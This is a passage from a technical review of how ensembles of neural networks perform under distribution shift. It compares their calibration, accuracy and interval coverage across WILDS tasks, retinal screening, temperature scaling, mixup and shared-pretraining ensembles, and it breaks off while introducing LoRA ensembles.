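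On ordinary web text, most of the measured ensembles still did worse than the larger model, though the gap generally narrowed as model size increased. The byte-level results show this with little extrapolation. Three models with 6.5 million parameters each had a combined NLL of 0.918, compared with 0.859 for one model of 21.4 million. Three models with 50.7 million each had a combined NLL of 0.795 (interpolated between two training budgets), compared with 0.764 for one of 170 million. The single model had about a tenth more parameters than the ensemble in both cases, and its advantage fell from 0.058 to 0.031.

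One pair of DataDecide models with 371 million parameters each beat a 759-million-parameter model trained on the same amount of data, at 0.559 against 0.565. The pair tied with a 598-million-parameter model that had seen more data and used nearly the same training compute as the pair. The larger models may have been at a disadvantage because they had not completed a learning-rate schedule designed for these budgets.

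### Specialised text

Ensembles did better on text unlike ordinary web pages. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested folk tunes in musical notation, written codes for molecules, records of chess games and computer-checkable mathematical proofs. Disagreement on these texts was sometimes several times as high as on web text. It still fell roughly as a power of model size, but the level and the exponent varied with the type of text. At the model sizes measured, many ensembles already beat single models of equal budget on these texts.

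This is the study's most direct evidence about shift, but each domain contributed only 32 passages, some of the material may have been in the training data, and the comparison used NLL rather than calibration error.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues present their findings as contrary to those of Abe and colleagues, but the two studies mostly address different questions, since the first compares models at a fixed budget and the second at equal performance on unshifted data. The findings would conflict if the same ensemble did worse than a larger model on web text but better on chess records or proofs, because that would be a form of effective robustness. The results on specialised data weakly suggest this, but nobody has yet tested it by plotting these language models against a single-model line.

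### Members that share part of their training

One way to make the ensemble cheaper is to train a single model for a while, copy it, and continue each copy with the data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this with their byte-level models. Copies that separated after an eighth of training kept 66% to 72% of the disagreement of independent models. Copies that separated after five eighths kept only 25% to 38%. With $s$ as the shared fraction of training, the lost share of disagreement was approximately

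$$0.857\, s^{0.445}.$$

This formula predicts that a pair that separates halfway through training loses 63% of its disagreement and saves only a quarter of the training compute. The formula is a fit to four branching points, with one parent model at each size. It cannot hold near $s = 1$, where the copies are identical and the loss must be 100%, but the formula gives 86%.

Rewarding the copies for disagreeing did not make up for the loss. In the strongest version of the experiment, the reward more than doubled disagreement, but the members' average individual loss also rose, cancelling 93% to 106% of the added gain. Training only small add-on weight matrices (LoRA) after the copies separated reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four.

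## Benchmarks with shifts that occur in the real world

Real-world shifts, such as a new hospital, camera, year or population, change several properties of the data at once and by uncontrolled amounts, whereas an artificial corruption changes one property of an image by a set amount. In tests on data with real-world shifts, ensembling made image classifiers more accurate and much less overconfident, but had almost no effect on most fine-tuned text classifiers. The ensembles were still overconfident on many datasets.

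### Why real shifts are harder to study

Real shifts don't come in preset levels of strength. In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) tried to measure strength by how much a network's average error rose from held-out data to shifted test data. Larger increases generally went with less reliable uncertainty estimates. This is partly circular, because larger errors are more likely to fall outside an interval of a given width. The researchers also considered geography as a guide to strength. For networks trained on aerial photographs of Austin and Chicago, they thought that Vienna or a county in Washington State might be a smaller shift than rural Austria, but the results showed no clear trend.

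The causes of a drop in performance under shift are also hard to separate. Liang and Zou (2022), in *MetaShift*, point out that benchmarks of real shifts lack systematic records of how their datasets differ. Sometimes the cause lies partly in the network. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, tested a network on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. The network used batch normalisation, which rescales internal signals with averages stored during training. The drop disappeared when they used averages from the test images instead. Every member of an ensemble of such networks would have had the same fault.

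Comparisons are noisier too. Ten thousand images from one new hospital are still only one example of a new hospital.

### Six tasks from WILDS

Camelyon17 belongs to WILDS, a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications. Seligmann and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because of the batch normalisation problem and used six others:

| Dataset | Task | Source of the shift |
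|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Identify animals in photographs | New camera locations |
| FMoW | Classify land use in satellite images | Different years |
| RxRx1 | Identify the genetic treatment that cells received | New experimental batches |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellite images | New African countries |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Comments that mention particular demographic groups |
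| Amazon | Predict a review's star rating | New reviewers |

They compared ordinary networks with Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG, a Laplace approximation and several kinds of variational inference, then built ensembles of most of these. To tell overconfidence from underconfidence, they removed the absolute value from ECE:

$$\text{sECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{|B_j|}{n}\,\big(\text{acc}(B_j) - \text{conf}(B_j)\big).$$

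Without the absolute value, ECE equals accuracy minus average confidence regardless of the bins, so a negative value means overconfidence and a positive one means underconfidence. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so the researchers also reported ordinary ECE. The two scores usually had nearly the same magnitude, because most models were either overconfident or underconfident on almost all their predictions.

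The table compares single ordinary networks with deep ensembles of four or five on the shifted data. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Dataset | Accuracy, single | Ensemble | sECE, single | Ensemble | NLL, single | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 70.8 | 75.2 | −0.140 | −0.015 | 1.51 | 1.07 |
| FMoW, worst region | 31.0 | 34.2 | −0.526 | −0.271 | 5.44 | 3.45 |
| RxRx1 | 8.3 | 12.2 | −0.262 | −0.061 | 7.20 | 5.68 |
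| CivilComments, worst group | 42.0 | 41.9 | −0.353 | −0.349 | 1.46 | 1.42 |
| Amazon | 65.5 | 65.9 | −0.067 | −0.058 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The ensembles clearly outperformed the single networks on all three image datasets, even though their members started from the same pretrained network and differed at first only in a new output layer. On RxRx1, the single network had a worse NLL than the 7.04 that results from giving all 1,139 treatments equal probability, while the ensemble had a better one. The reported error bars for the ensembles are probably too narrow, because each ensemble left out a different one of the same six networks, so any two ensembles shared four of their five members.

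Using Bayesian neural networks as ensemble members added little. An ensemble of SWAG networks reached 76.2% accuracy on iWildCam and 12.6% on RxRx1, but was slightly more overconfident than the plain ensemble on both. Stein variational gradient descent, which trains several networks together and pushes their weights apart, did no better than a single network on RxRx1 and was more overconfident.

### Text classifiers and poverty maps

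On CivilComments, averaging lowered confidence on the worst group only from 77.3% to 76.8%, whereas confidence in FMoW's worst region fell from 84% to 61%. The text classifiers must have made nearly the same predictions as one another. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that members starting from shared pretrained weights converged to the same solution, but the image classifiers also started from shared weights. Short training is unlikely to explain the similarity, since the CivilComments networks received 84,000 updates, not many fewer than the 97,000 for the iWildCam networks.

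Variational inference in the last layer improved accuracy much more. On CivilComments, it raised worst-group accuracy from 42.0% to 53.7%, but NLL worsened from 1.46 to 2.19. On Amazon, it raised accuracy from 65.5% to 69.5% but more than doubled ECE. Ensembling these Amazon networks lowered NLL from 0.90 to 0.75, so ensembling did help at least one text classifier.

A score for the worst group can mislead. On CivilComments, SWAG cut that group's ECE from 0.353 to 0.197 by lowering confidence, but this also moved the signed error over all comments from −0.012 to +0.152, which is severe underconfidence.

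On PovertyMap, the correlation between predicted and true wealth was 0.487 ± 0.074 for a single network and 0.520 ± 0.075 for the ensemble, a difference well within the noise. Much of the noise arises because some of the five ways of dividing the countries are harder than others. Comparing the methods within each division would remove this variation.

The ensemble was better calibrated on PovertyMap, but the comparison is flawed because the single networks' intervals were far too narrow. Each network assumed a fixed standard deviation of 0.1 around its prediction, while the typical error of a single network was about 0.5. The ensemble improved calibration simply by widening the intervals.

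Seligmann and colleagues list several limits on their conclusions. They had only one large regression dataset, they used the same small transformer, DistilBERT, for both text tasks, and their WILDS results, except those on PovertyMap, apply only to fine-tuned networks.

### Referring uncertain patients to a doctor

Hospitals could use a network's uncertainty to decide which cases a doctor should see. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*. They trained networks to detect sight-threatening disease in 35,126 retinal photographs from the United States and tested them on 2,929 from India, taken with different equipment. They set aside the most uncertain cases for a doctor and scored the network on the rest.

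One of their scores was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen diseased eye gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing would score 50%. The table gives results on the Indian images, in per cent, for different shares of patients referred. Each ensemble has three members.

| Method | AUC, none referred | Half | 70% | Accuracy, none referred | Half | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
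| Single network | 92.2 | 80.1 | 55.4 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 85.4 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.2 | 91.2 | 67.4 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 90.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.0 | 87.4 | 65.3 | 86.8 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 94.1 | 86.8 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 88.0 | 87.7 |
| Variational inference | 91.4 | 93.8 | 93.0 | 84.1 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| Ensemble with variational inference | 93.2 | 94.9 | 94.2 | 87.0 | 93.7 | 94.0 |

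On the Indian images, referring more patients lowered AUC for most methods, when it should have improved the remaining predictions. Without referral, the shift caused no apparent harm. The deep ensemble's AUC was higher on the Indian images than on American ones (94.2% against 90.3%), and nearly every method met the British National Health Service's minimum standard for automated screening.

The deep ensemble's uncertainty estimates were still better than random referral, although Band and colleagues take such a fall in accuracy as a sign that they are not. Referring the most uncertain half of the images raised the ensemble's accuracy to 92.4%, whereas random referral would leave it at about 87.5%. The problem was among its most confident predictions, where the error rate was 9.9% for the most confident 30% of images but, by subtraction, only about 4% for the next 20%.

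Variational inference had one of the lowest AUCs on American images but the best referral performance on Indian images, and ensembling variational inference networks improved referral further. Ensembling dropout networks did not improve referral on the Indian images.

Referral worked well under another shift, in which Band and colleagues trained networks on eyes with at most moderate disease and tested them on severe cases. Accuracy rose steadily as the networks referred more patients to a doctor. This shift may have caused less trouble because severe disease often looks like a stronger version of moderate disease.

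### Prediction intervals that miss too often

In regression, a 90% prediction interval should contain the true value nine times out of ten. Gustafsson and colleagues adjusted every method's intervals to do this on held-out data, then measured how often they contained the true value on shifted images. Each ensemble had five ResNet-34 networks. The first two columns below compare a single network whose intervals all have the same width with an ensemble whose intervals widen when its members disagree. In the last two, each network also predicts a variance, as in the 2017 recipe. All figures are percentages.

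| Quantity predicted, and shift | Single, fixed width | Ensemble | Single, predicted variance | Ensemble, predicted variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth, new African countries | 87.1 | 87.3 | 84.5 | 86.6 |
| Heart volume, relaxed instead of contracted | 60.3 | 70.7 | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| Brain tumour area, new scans | 88.6 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 86.8 |
| Skin lesion area, Austria to Australia | 70.8 | 74.2 | 79.7 | 82.3 |
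| Area of cell nuclei, new hospital | 84.1 | 81.3 | 58.9 | 54.9 |
| Building area, US cities to rural Austria | 63.8 | 77.2 | 69.9 | 81.2 |

No method reached 90% on any of the six. The fixed-width intervals come from conformal prediction. It guarantees coverage only if the training and test data are exchangeable, as they are when both come from the same distribution, so the guarantee does not hold under shift.

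With both kinds of interval, ensembling raised coverage on the same four datasets and lowered it on brain tumours and cell nuclei. The ensembles' intervals were usually narrower on held-out data, so the gains did not come from generally wider intervals. The researchers could not explain the poor results on cell nuclei.

The wealth data are a version of PovertyMap. Coverage here is close to 90%, which supports the view that much of the overconfidence in the WILDS experiment came from its fixed standard deviation.

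Rejecting uncertain inputs did not restore coverage. On the heart scans, the researchers discarded the 31% of images on which ensemble members' predictions varied most, and coverage fell from 79.6% to 76.3%. They also tried rejecting images by a score based on how unusual an image's internal features were. This raised the ensemble's coverage from 59% to 88% when the task was to count cells in synthetic images and the test counts went beyond the training range. On the heart scans, they rejected 35% of the images using this score, and coverage was still only 80%.

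### Translation and driving

*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) tested ensembles on translation and on predicting vehicle motion. Its weather experiment used decision trees, not neural networks. For translation, an ensemble of three transformers was trained mostly on news and parliamentary text. On news, it scored 0.56 points higher than a single transformer on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. On Reddit posts full of slang and misspellings, the gain was 0.54 points. The ensemble and the single model both scored about 8.5 points lower on Reddit than on news, so ensembling recovered very little of the loss.

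For driving, the researchers trained networks on dry-weather scenes from Moscow and tested them in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. Combining five networks reduced the average position error by 7% in Moscow and 8% in the new cities. The ensemble's uncertainty barely distinguished scenes in the new cities from those in Moscow, with an AUC of 52%. It still helped rank errors, perhaps because traffic is hard to predict in any city.

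### Comparison with the corruption experiments

Seligmann and colleagues also ran their methods on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which allows a comparison within one study. They measured how far each method's predictions were from those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo using total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities.

| Method | sECE, clean | sECE, strength 3 | sECE, strength 5 | Accuracy, strength 5 | Distance, strength 5 |
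|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | −0.045 | −0.128 | −0.217 | 68.9% | 0.390 |
| Deep ensemble | +0.003 | −0.027 | −0.075 | 73.3% | 0.310 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | +0.031 | 0.000 | −0.069 | 66.6% | 0.234 |
| Ensemble of SWAG networks | +0.099 | +0.117 | +0.082 | 72.8% | 0.228 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | +0.068 | +0.017 | −0.054 | 59.2% | 0 |

The dropout ensemble went from underconfident to overconfident as the corruption grew. As in the study by Izmailov and colleagues, being closer to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did not mean being more accurate: the dropout ensemble was closer to it than the deep ensemble but made more errors. (Seligmann and colleagues also mention the disagreement between its chains.)

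For image classifiers, the real shifts and the corruptions agree on the main point: averaging reduces overconfidence but often not by enough. The results differ on whether the benefit grows under shift:

| Dataset and measure | Unshifted, single | Ensemble | Shifted, single | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, strength 5, ECE | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.217 | 0.075 |
| RxRx1, ECE | 0.232 | 0.066 | 0.262 | 0.071 |
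| PovertyMap, interval error | 0.348 | 0.228 | 0.382 | 0.283 |
| Amazon, ECE | 0.049 | 0.040 | 0.067 | 0.058 |

(The interval error is the average gap between the promised and actual coverage at several confidence levels.)

The ensemble's advantage in ECE quadrupled on CIFAR-10, from 0.035 to 0.142, but barely changed on the datasets with real-world shifts. This is probably because those shifts made the single networks only slightly more overconfident, leaving little extra overconfidence for averaging to correct.

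The referral results agree less well with the corruption experiments. Ovadia and colleagues could not get variational inference to work well on ImageNet, but on the Indian retinal images it gave more useful uncertainty than a deep ensemble. Calibration rankings on corrupted photographs are therefore weak evidence about which method a clinic should use to choose patients for referral.

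## Studies that combine ensembling with temperature scaling and data augmentation

Most of the ensembles described so far had overconfident members, and averaging their predictions improved calibration by lowering confidence. Temperature scaling and some kinds of data augmentation also lower confidence. If they have already made the members well calibrated on unshifted data, averaging can make the ensemble underconfident there. Averaging may still help under shift, where the same members usually become overconfident again.

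### Ensembles of well-calibrated networks

Wu and Gales trained ten networks of each of four architectures on CIFAR-100 and averaged each set of ten. They did not use temperature scaling at this stage. All figures are percentages on unshifted test images.

| Architecture | Accuracy, single | Ensemble | ECE, single | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 42.1 | 49.2 | 2.9 | 11.6 |
| DenseNet-100 | 76.0 | 81.3 | 11.7 | 2.5 |
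| DenseNet-121 | 78.9 | 82.7 | 9.4 | 1.6 |
| Wide ResNet | 80.1 | 83.5 | 4.8 | 3.2 |

Averaging greatly improved the calibration of the overconfident DenseNets. LeNet, a small, old network, was already fairly well calibrated, and averaging quadrupled its ECE.

Rahaman and Thiery showed the same effect within one architecture. They trained ResNets on all of CIFAR-100 and used temperature scaling either on each member or on the averaged prediction:

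| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, unscaled | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| Their average | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Single networks, each scaled | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Their average | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 | 0.331 |
| Unscaled average, then scaled | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 | 0.303 |

Temperature scaling made the single networks well calibrated, but their average had an ECE of 13.2% because averaging raised accuracy by 7.6 points and lowered confidence by roughly 6. The average still had much better NLL and Brier scores than its members (some improvement is mathematically guaranteed), so ensembling remained worthwhile even though it no longer improved calibration.

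Rahaman and Thiery found that even the unscaled ensemble was underconfident, since the best temperature for the averaged prediction was below 1 in all their experiments. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* reports a similar case, in which ensembles that forecast El Niño had a worse ECE than almost all their members. Temperature scaling the ensembles brought their ECE into the members' range.

The underconfidence applies only to the class the ensemble chooses. Wu and Gales also proved that if each member's average probability for every class equals that class's frequency, the same is true of the ensemble. An ensemble can therefore predict the right overall share of cats while being underconfident about the images it labels as cats.

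### Mixup and other softened labels

Mixup is a form of data augmentation that blends two training images and their labels. With a random weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the network trains on

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j .$$

A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog is labelled 0.7 "cat" and 0.3 "dog", so the network learns to be less confident. This often improves a single network's calibration, but Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) found in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* that training on such blends made ensembles underconfident. The table gives their results, in per cent, for deep ensembles of four Wide ResNets. The corrupted figures are averages over all corruption types and strengths.

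| Augmentation | CIFAR-10 accuracy, clean | Corrupted | CIFAR-10 ECE, clean | Corrupted | CIFAR-100 ECE, clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 96.7 | 76.8 | 0.8 | 9.8 | 2.1 | 13.8 |
| Mixup | 97.1 | 83.3 | 6.2 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| CAMixup | 97.0 | 83.0 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 8.6 |
| AugMix | 97.4 | 89.5 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 6.7 |

Mixup increased the ensemble's ECE on clean images by a factor of four to eight but reduced it on corrupted images. Mixup lowers confidence, which worsens calibration when an ensemble is already calibrated and improves it when corruption has made the ensemble overconfident. Mixup also raised accuracy on corrupted images, which by itself reduces overconfidence.

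Wen and colleagues saw the same problem with BatchEnsemble and Monte Carlo dropout, and strong label smoothing also worsened calibration. Rahaman and Thiery found that averaging the predictions of a mixup-trained dropout network raised its ECE on CIFAR-100 from 4.9% to 9.1%.

Wen and colleagues proposed CAMixup ("confidence adjusted mixup") as a remedy. After each pass through the training data, CAMixup compares accuracy with average confidence for each class on held-out images. During the next pass, it applies mixup only to classes on which the model is overconfident. With BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-10, it applied mixup to cats and dogs in over 80% of the passes and to cars and ships in under 10%.

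CAMixup worked well for BatchEnsemble. ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images was 1.8% without mixup, 6.4% with mixup and 1.2% with CAMixup. For deep ensembles, CAMixup only partly fixed the problem (see the table), and Wen and colleagues left a full fix to future work. Adding temperature scaling to CAMixup improved calibration further on clean images but not on corrupted ones.

AugMix blends several altered versions of one image and keeps the original label. Wen and colleagues therefore expected it to combine well with ensembling, and concluded that it gave the best-calibrated deep ensembles on both clean and corrupted data. Their results support this for CIFAR-10. On clean CIFAR-100 images, however, AugMix raised the ensemble's ECE from 2.1% to 5.1%, so keeping the original label does not guarantee good calibration.

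In *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*, Stickland and Murray (2020) gave each ensemble member a different augmentation and mixed in some unaltered images to protect calibration on unshifted data. They report better accuracy and calibration on both unshifted and shifted data.

### Scaling the members or their average

Rahaman and Thiery mainly studied small training sets, such as 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 or 5,000 from CIFAR-100, where a single network's calibration is often poor. They averaged 30 networks trained with mixup and compared three ways of using temperature scaling:

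- Fit a separate temperature to each member, then average.
- Use one temperature for all members, chosen so that their average has the lowest NLL.
- Average first, then fit a temperature to the result. They call this "pool-then-calibrate".

In the last method, the scaled probability of class $k$ is

$$p_T(k) = \frac{\bar p(k)^{1/T}}{\sum_j \bar p(j)^{1/T}} .$$

Calibrating each member with its own temperature worked worst of the three methods on most datasets and scores, because averaging calibrated members makes the ensemble underconfident. The other two methods performed about equally well. Fitting a single temperature for the whole ensemble leaves each member slightly overconfident, so that their average is well calibrated. Pool-then-calibrate could halve the ECE of an unscaled ensemble on these small datasets while keeping the ensemble's gains in NLL and Brier score. For CIFAR-10, 50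 labelled held-out images were enough to fit the temperature, but fitting it on the training images did not work.

Whether a temperature is fitted to the members or to the ensemble thus matters more than whether one divides by it before or after averaging. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, confirmed that a shared temperature and pool-then-calibrate give similar results. They also note that tuning an ensemble as a whole requires held-out examples that no member has trained on, and an ensemble built from cross-validation folds has none. As a compromise, they propose giving the members held-out sets that partly overlap.

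Temperature scaling is certain to preserve the ensemble's choice of class only if it is applied after the members' probabilities are averaged. Suppose three members assign probabilities of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.40 to the first of two classes, for an average of 0.58. Scaling each member first with a temperature of 0.25 changes these probabilities to 1.00, 0.16 and 0.16, which average 0.44, so the ensemble picks the second class instead. Such reversals seem to be rare. In the experiments by Wu and Gales, scaling before averaging never changed accuracy by more than 0.07 points.

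Wu and Gales also tried a separate temperature for each of six ranges of the ensemble's confidence. For the Wide ResNets on CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 3.2% without scaling to 1.8% with one temperature and 1.2% with six. They chose temperatures to minimise ECE rather than NLL, which can worsen NLL. For DenseNet-100, a single temperature improved ECE from 2.5% to 1.8% but increased NLL from 0.670 to 0.685.

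### The best order under real shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues tested the order of scaling and averaging on data with real shifts. Four of their eight tasks were medical: grading breast density on mammograms from new scanners, finding disease in chest X-rays from another hospital system, grading diabetic eye disease in photographs from other countries, and detecting cancer in tissue with different staining. The other four used ordinary photographs. The shift came from new subtypes of familiar categories in two of these tasks, new wildlife cameras in the third, and drawings and paintings in place of photographs in the fourth.

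They trained 420 classifiers. For each task, they trained six architectures from random initial weights and fine-tuned four or five large pretrained networks. They trained each one with five losses, including ordinary cross-entropy, label smoothing, and label smoothing combined with a penalty on confident predictions. They then built ensembles of three classifiers drawn at random, without mixing those trained from scratch with the fine-tuned ones.

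Under shift, the ensembles had better ECE and Brier scores than their members with every calibration method tested. Fitting a temperature to each member before averaging consistently gave a lower ECE on shifted data than scaling the average. On unshifted data, scaling the average gave the lower ECE in five of the eight tasks.

The underconfidence that averaging causes can explain this reversal. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that well-calibrated members have an average that is 83% accurate and 76% confident on unshifted data. Scaling the average would fix its calibration by raising its confidence to 83%. Now suppose that a shift lowers the average's accuracy to 65% and its confidence to 70%, so that it is overconfident by 5 points. The same scaling would raise its confidence to perhaps 77% and widen the gap to 12 points. Scaling only the members leaves the ensemble underconfident on unshifted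 data, which offsets some of the overconfidence that the shift causes.

Pool-then-calibrate did best in the earlier work because Rahaman and Thiery compared the orders of pooling and calibration on unshifted data, and Wu and Gales also used only unshifted data. Rahaman and Thiery ran one shifted test, on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, but its published results compare pool-then-calibrate only with single networks and an unscaled ensemble. ECE was 6.6% for the single networks, 15.1% for the unscaled ensemble and 1.7% for pool-then-calibrate. The networks were trained with mixup on 1,000 images, and their averaged predictions were apparently still underconfident on the noisy images, so raising the confidence improved calibration. The same correction could worsen calibration if the members were overconfident or the shift were stronger.

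Roschewitz and colleagues also tried adding texture photographs unrelated to the task to the held-out images used to fit the temperature. They added about one for every ten ordinary images and labelled each as equally likely to belong to every class. This raises the fitted temperature and lowers confidence. It improved the calibration of single networks under shift on all eight tasks, but often worsened it somewhat on unshifted data. It often made ensembles less well calibrated, on shifted data in three of the medical tasks and even more clearly on unshifted data, probably because averaging and the texture images both lower confidence and together lower it too far.

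A similar trade-off appeared without temperature scaling. Ensembles whose members were trained with label smoothing and the confidence penalty were much better calibrated under shift on every task than ensembles trained with ordinary cross-entropy, but their ECE on unshifted data was worse in five tasks.

The members of these ensembles could have different architectures, whereas the members of a deep ensemble usually differ only in their random seeds. Members with different architectures probably disagree more, so averaging them would lower confidence more. The advantage of scaling members before averaging may therefore be smaller or larger in an ensemble of seeds, depending on how overconfident the members become under the shift.

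### Averaging a standard and a robust model

Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, combined a standard model with a very different, robust model trained to avoid unreliable cues for each task. On most tasks, the standard model was more accurate on unshifted data, and the robust model was more accurate under shift. They fitted a temperature to each model so that its average confidence matched its accuracy on unshifted data, then averaged the two models' probabilities. The method uses no shifted data.

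| Average accuracy over 11 natural shifts | Unshifted | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust model | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3% | 74.5% |

Calibration determines how much each model influences the ensemble. If one model is far more overconfident than the other, its probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and its answer is nearly always the ensemble's answer. Across these 11 datasets and three others, calibrating the models first raised the ensemble's accuracy on shifted data from 73.1% to 74.7%. Weighting the models to maximise accuracy on unshifted data gave only 72.1%. Networks that differ only in their seeds are usually overconfident to a similar degree, so this correction is less necessary for them.

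Kumar and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which the two models' outputs are independent once the true class is known. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(y \mid f_1, f_2) \;\propto\; P(y \mid f_1)\,P(y \mid f_2).$$

If both models are calibrated, multiplying their probabilities is the most accurate way to combine them. In practice, the researchers averaged the probabilities, which worked somewhat more reliably under shift.

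The analysis also predicts that the ensemble will be at least as accurate as either model if the standard model's cues are weaker or missing in the shifted data, but that the standard model will pull it towards wrong answers if those cues point to the wrong class. The cues are misleading in this way in Waterbirds, where most training photographs show waterbirds against water and landbirds against land, and the test focuses on birds against the opposite background. On Waterbirds and two text datasets with similar reversals, the ensemble's accuracy fell between those of its members. By subtraction from the published averages, it was about 75% on these three datasets, compared with 83% for the robust model and 61% for the standard one.

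These results concern accuracy, so they do not show whether the combined probabilities were calibrated. The members' own probabilities were still miscalibrated after temperature scaling. The standard model's average ECE was 1.6% on unshifted data and 11.3% on shifted data, and the robust model's was 2.3% and 6.8%. On some shifted data, the standard model was less accurate than the robust model but more confident, which gave it too much influence on the average.

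## Ensembles of networks that share pretraining

Engineers now build most models by fine-tuning a large network, already trained on general data, for a specific task. Fine-tuning one network five times takes far less compute than pretraining five, but the members start with the same learned features. If those features miss something that matters on shifted data, every member is likely to miss it. In the benchmarks of real shifts, most fine-tuned text classifiers gained almost nothing from averaging, although fine-tuned image classifiers did gain. Shared pretraining therefore limits disagreement between members but does not always remove it.

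### What can still vary

*Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) lists three sources of variety between fine-tuning runs of the language model BERT: the random weights of the new output layer, the order of the training examples, and dropout. The fine-tuned weights usually stay close to the pretrained ones, so the ensemble's members are alike and the ensemble is only marginally better than one network. Adding a lot of noise to the weights would make the members differ more but also make them less accurate.

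Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, measured how much accuracy an ensemble loses when its members share pretraining. They used five ResNet-50 networks pretrained independently on ImageNet to compare two kinds of five-member ensemble. In one, all members started from the same pretrained network, and in the other, each started from a different one. On SUN-397, a set of photographs of places, accuracy was 62.2% with the shared start and 64.7% with separate starts. On CIFAR-100 it was 85.7% and 86.8%, and on CIFAR-10 the difference was only 0.2 points.

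The researchers then looked at networks whose weights lie on the straight line between two members' weights, $(1-t)\,w_1 + t\,w_2$. When the members came from the same pretrained network, accuracy stayed high along the whole line, so both members lay in one connected region of good solutions. Snapshot training with a high learning rate could push members out of this region, but those members overfitted and lost the benefit of pretraining, as their test accuracy fell while their training accuracy did not.

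A gentler version started every later member from the first fine-tuned network. It reached 64.2% on SUN-397, closing about four fifths of the gap. This advantage disappeared under shift, and the snapshot ensembles were less robust than ordinary repeated fine-tuning on corrupted CIFAR-100 images.

In *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), convolutional ensembles that stayed within one region nearly matched deep ensembles, but only after their members were trained to imitate networks from other regions. The region therefore contained enough variety for a strong ensemble, but ordinary training did not find it.

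### Members from different pretrained networks

If the pretrained network is the main thing members share, the obvious remedy is to use several pretrained networks. In *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*, Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020) tested this on 19 image tasks with 1,000 labelled examples each. Their pool of pretrained networks held 15 "generalists" and 244 "experts". The generalists were ResNet-50 networks pretrained from different seeds on 300 million images, and each expert specialised in one branch of the image categories.

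Fine-tuning the whole pool for every task would have taken too long, so the researchers first ranked the networks by how well a nearest-neighbour classifier worked on their features. They kept the best 15 and fine-tuned each with four settings. Greedy selection then picked up to 15 of the resulting 60 networks. The comparison ensembles had the same budget but started from a single generalist network.

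| What varies | Average accuracy over 19 tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing (one network) | 70.6% |
| Fine-tuning seed | 74.9% |
| Data augmentation | 73.7% |
| Fine-tuning hyperparameters | 75.6% |
| Pretraining seed (generalists) | 76.5% |
| Pretraining data (experts) | 76.4% |
| Generalists and experts together | 76.8% |
| Generalists and experts, with varied augmentation | 77.6% |

Ensembles built from different pretraining seeds beat those built from different fine-tuning seeds by 1.6 points. Part of that gap may come from the four settings, which were fixed across the fine-tuning seeds. The advantage over the ensemble with varied hyperparameters was 0.9 points. Variety alone was not enough, since the ensembles got worse in every group of tasks when the researchers picked pretrained networks at random instead of by the nearest-neighbour ranking.

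The experts were less independent than the description suggests, because Mustafa and colleagues made most of them by training one generalist for two more passes over a subset of the pretraining data. They shared nearly all their pretraining, yet they did about as well as the generalists. A little extra training on different data seems to be able to produce useful variety, whereas the language models that separated late and saw the same data in a different order lost most of their disagreement. The comparison between experts and generalists is loose, though, because there were 244 experts to select from and only 15 generalists.

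For the shifted tests, the researchers fine-tuned on ImageNet and compared an ensemble of experts with one whose members differed only in their fine-tuning hyperparameters. The test sets included corrupted photographs, newly collected ones, drawings, objects in unusual positions and video frames. The experts were slightly more accurate on unshifted images. Under shift they were more accurate on all but one of the test sets, by 2.2 points on average across all of them. These accuracy figures don't show whether the experts' confidence was better calibrated. The researchers also didn't check whether a single network with the same unshifted accuracy would have done equally well under shift.

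### Ensembles of low-rank adapters

Even repeated fine-tuning is expensive for a large language model, because each member is a full copy. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights $W_0$ and trains only a small addition to them. Member $m$ of a LoRA ensemble uses

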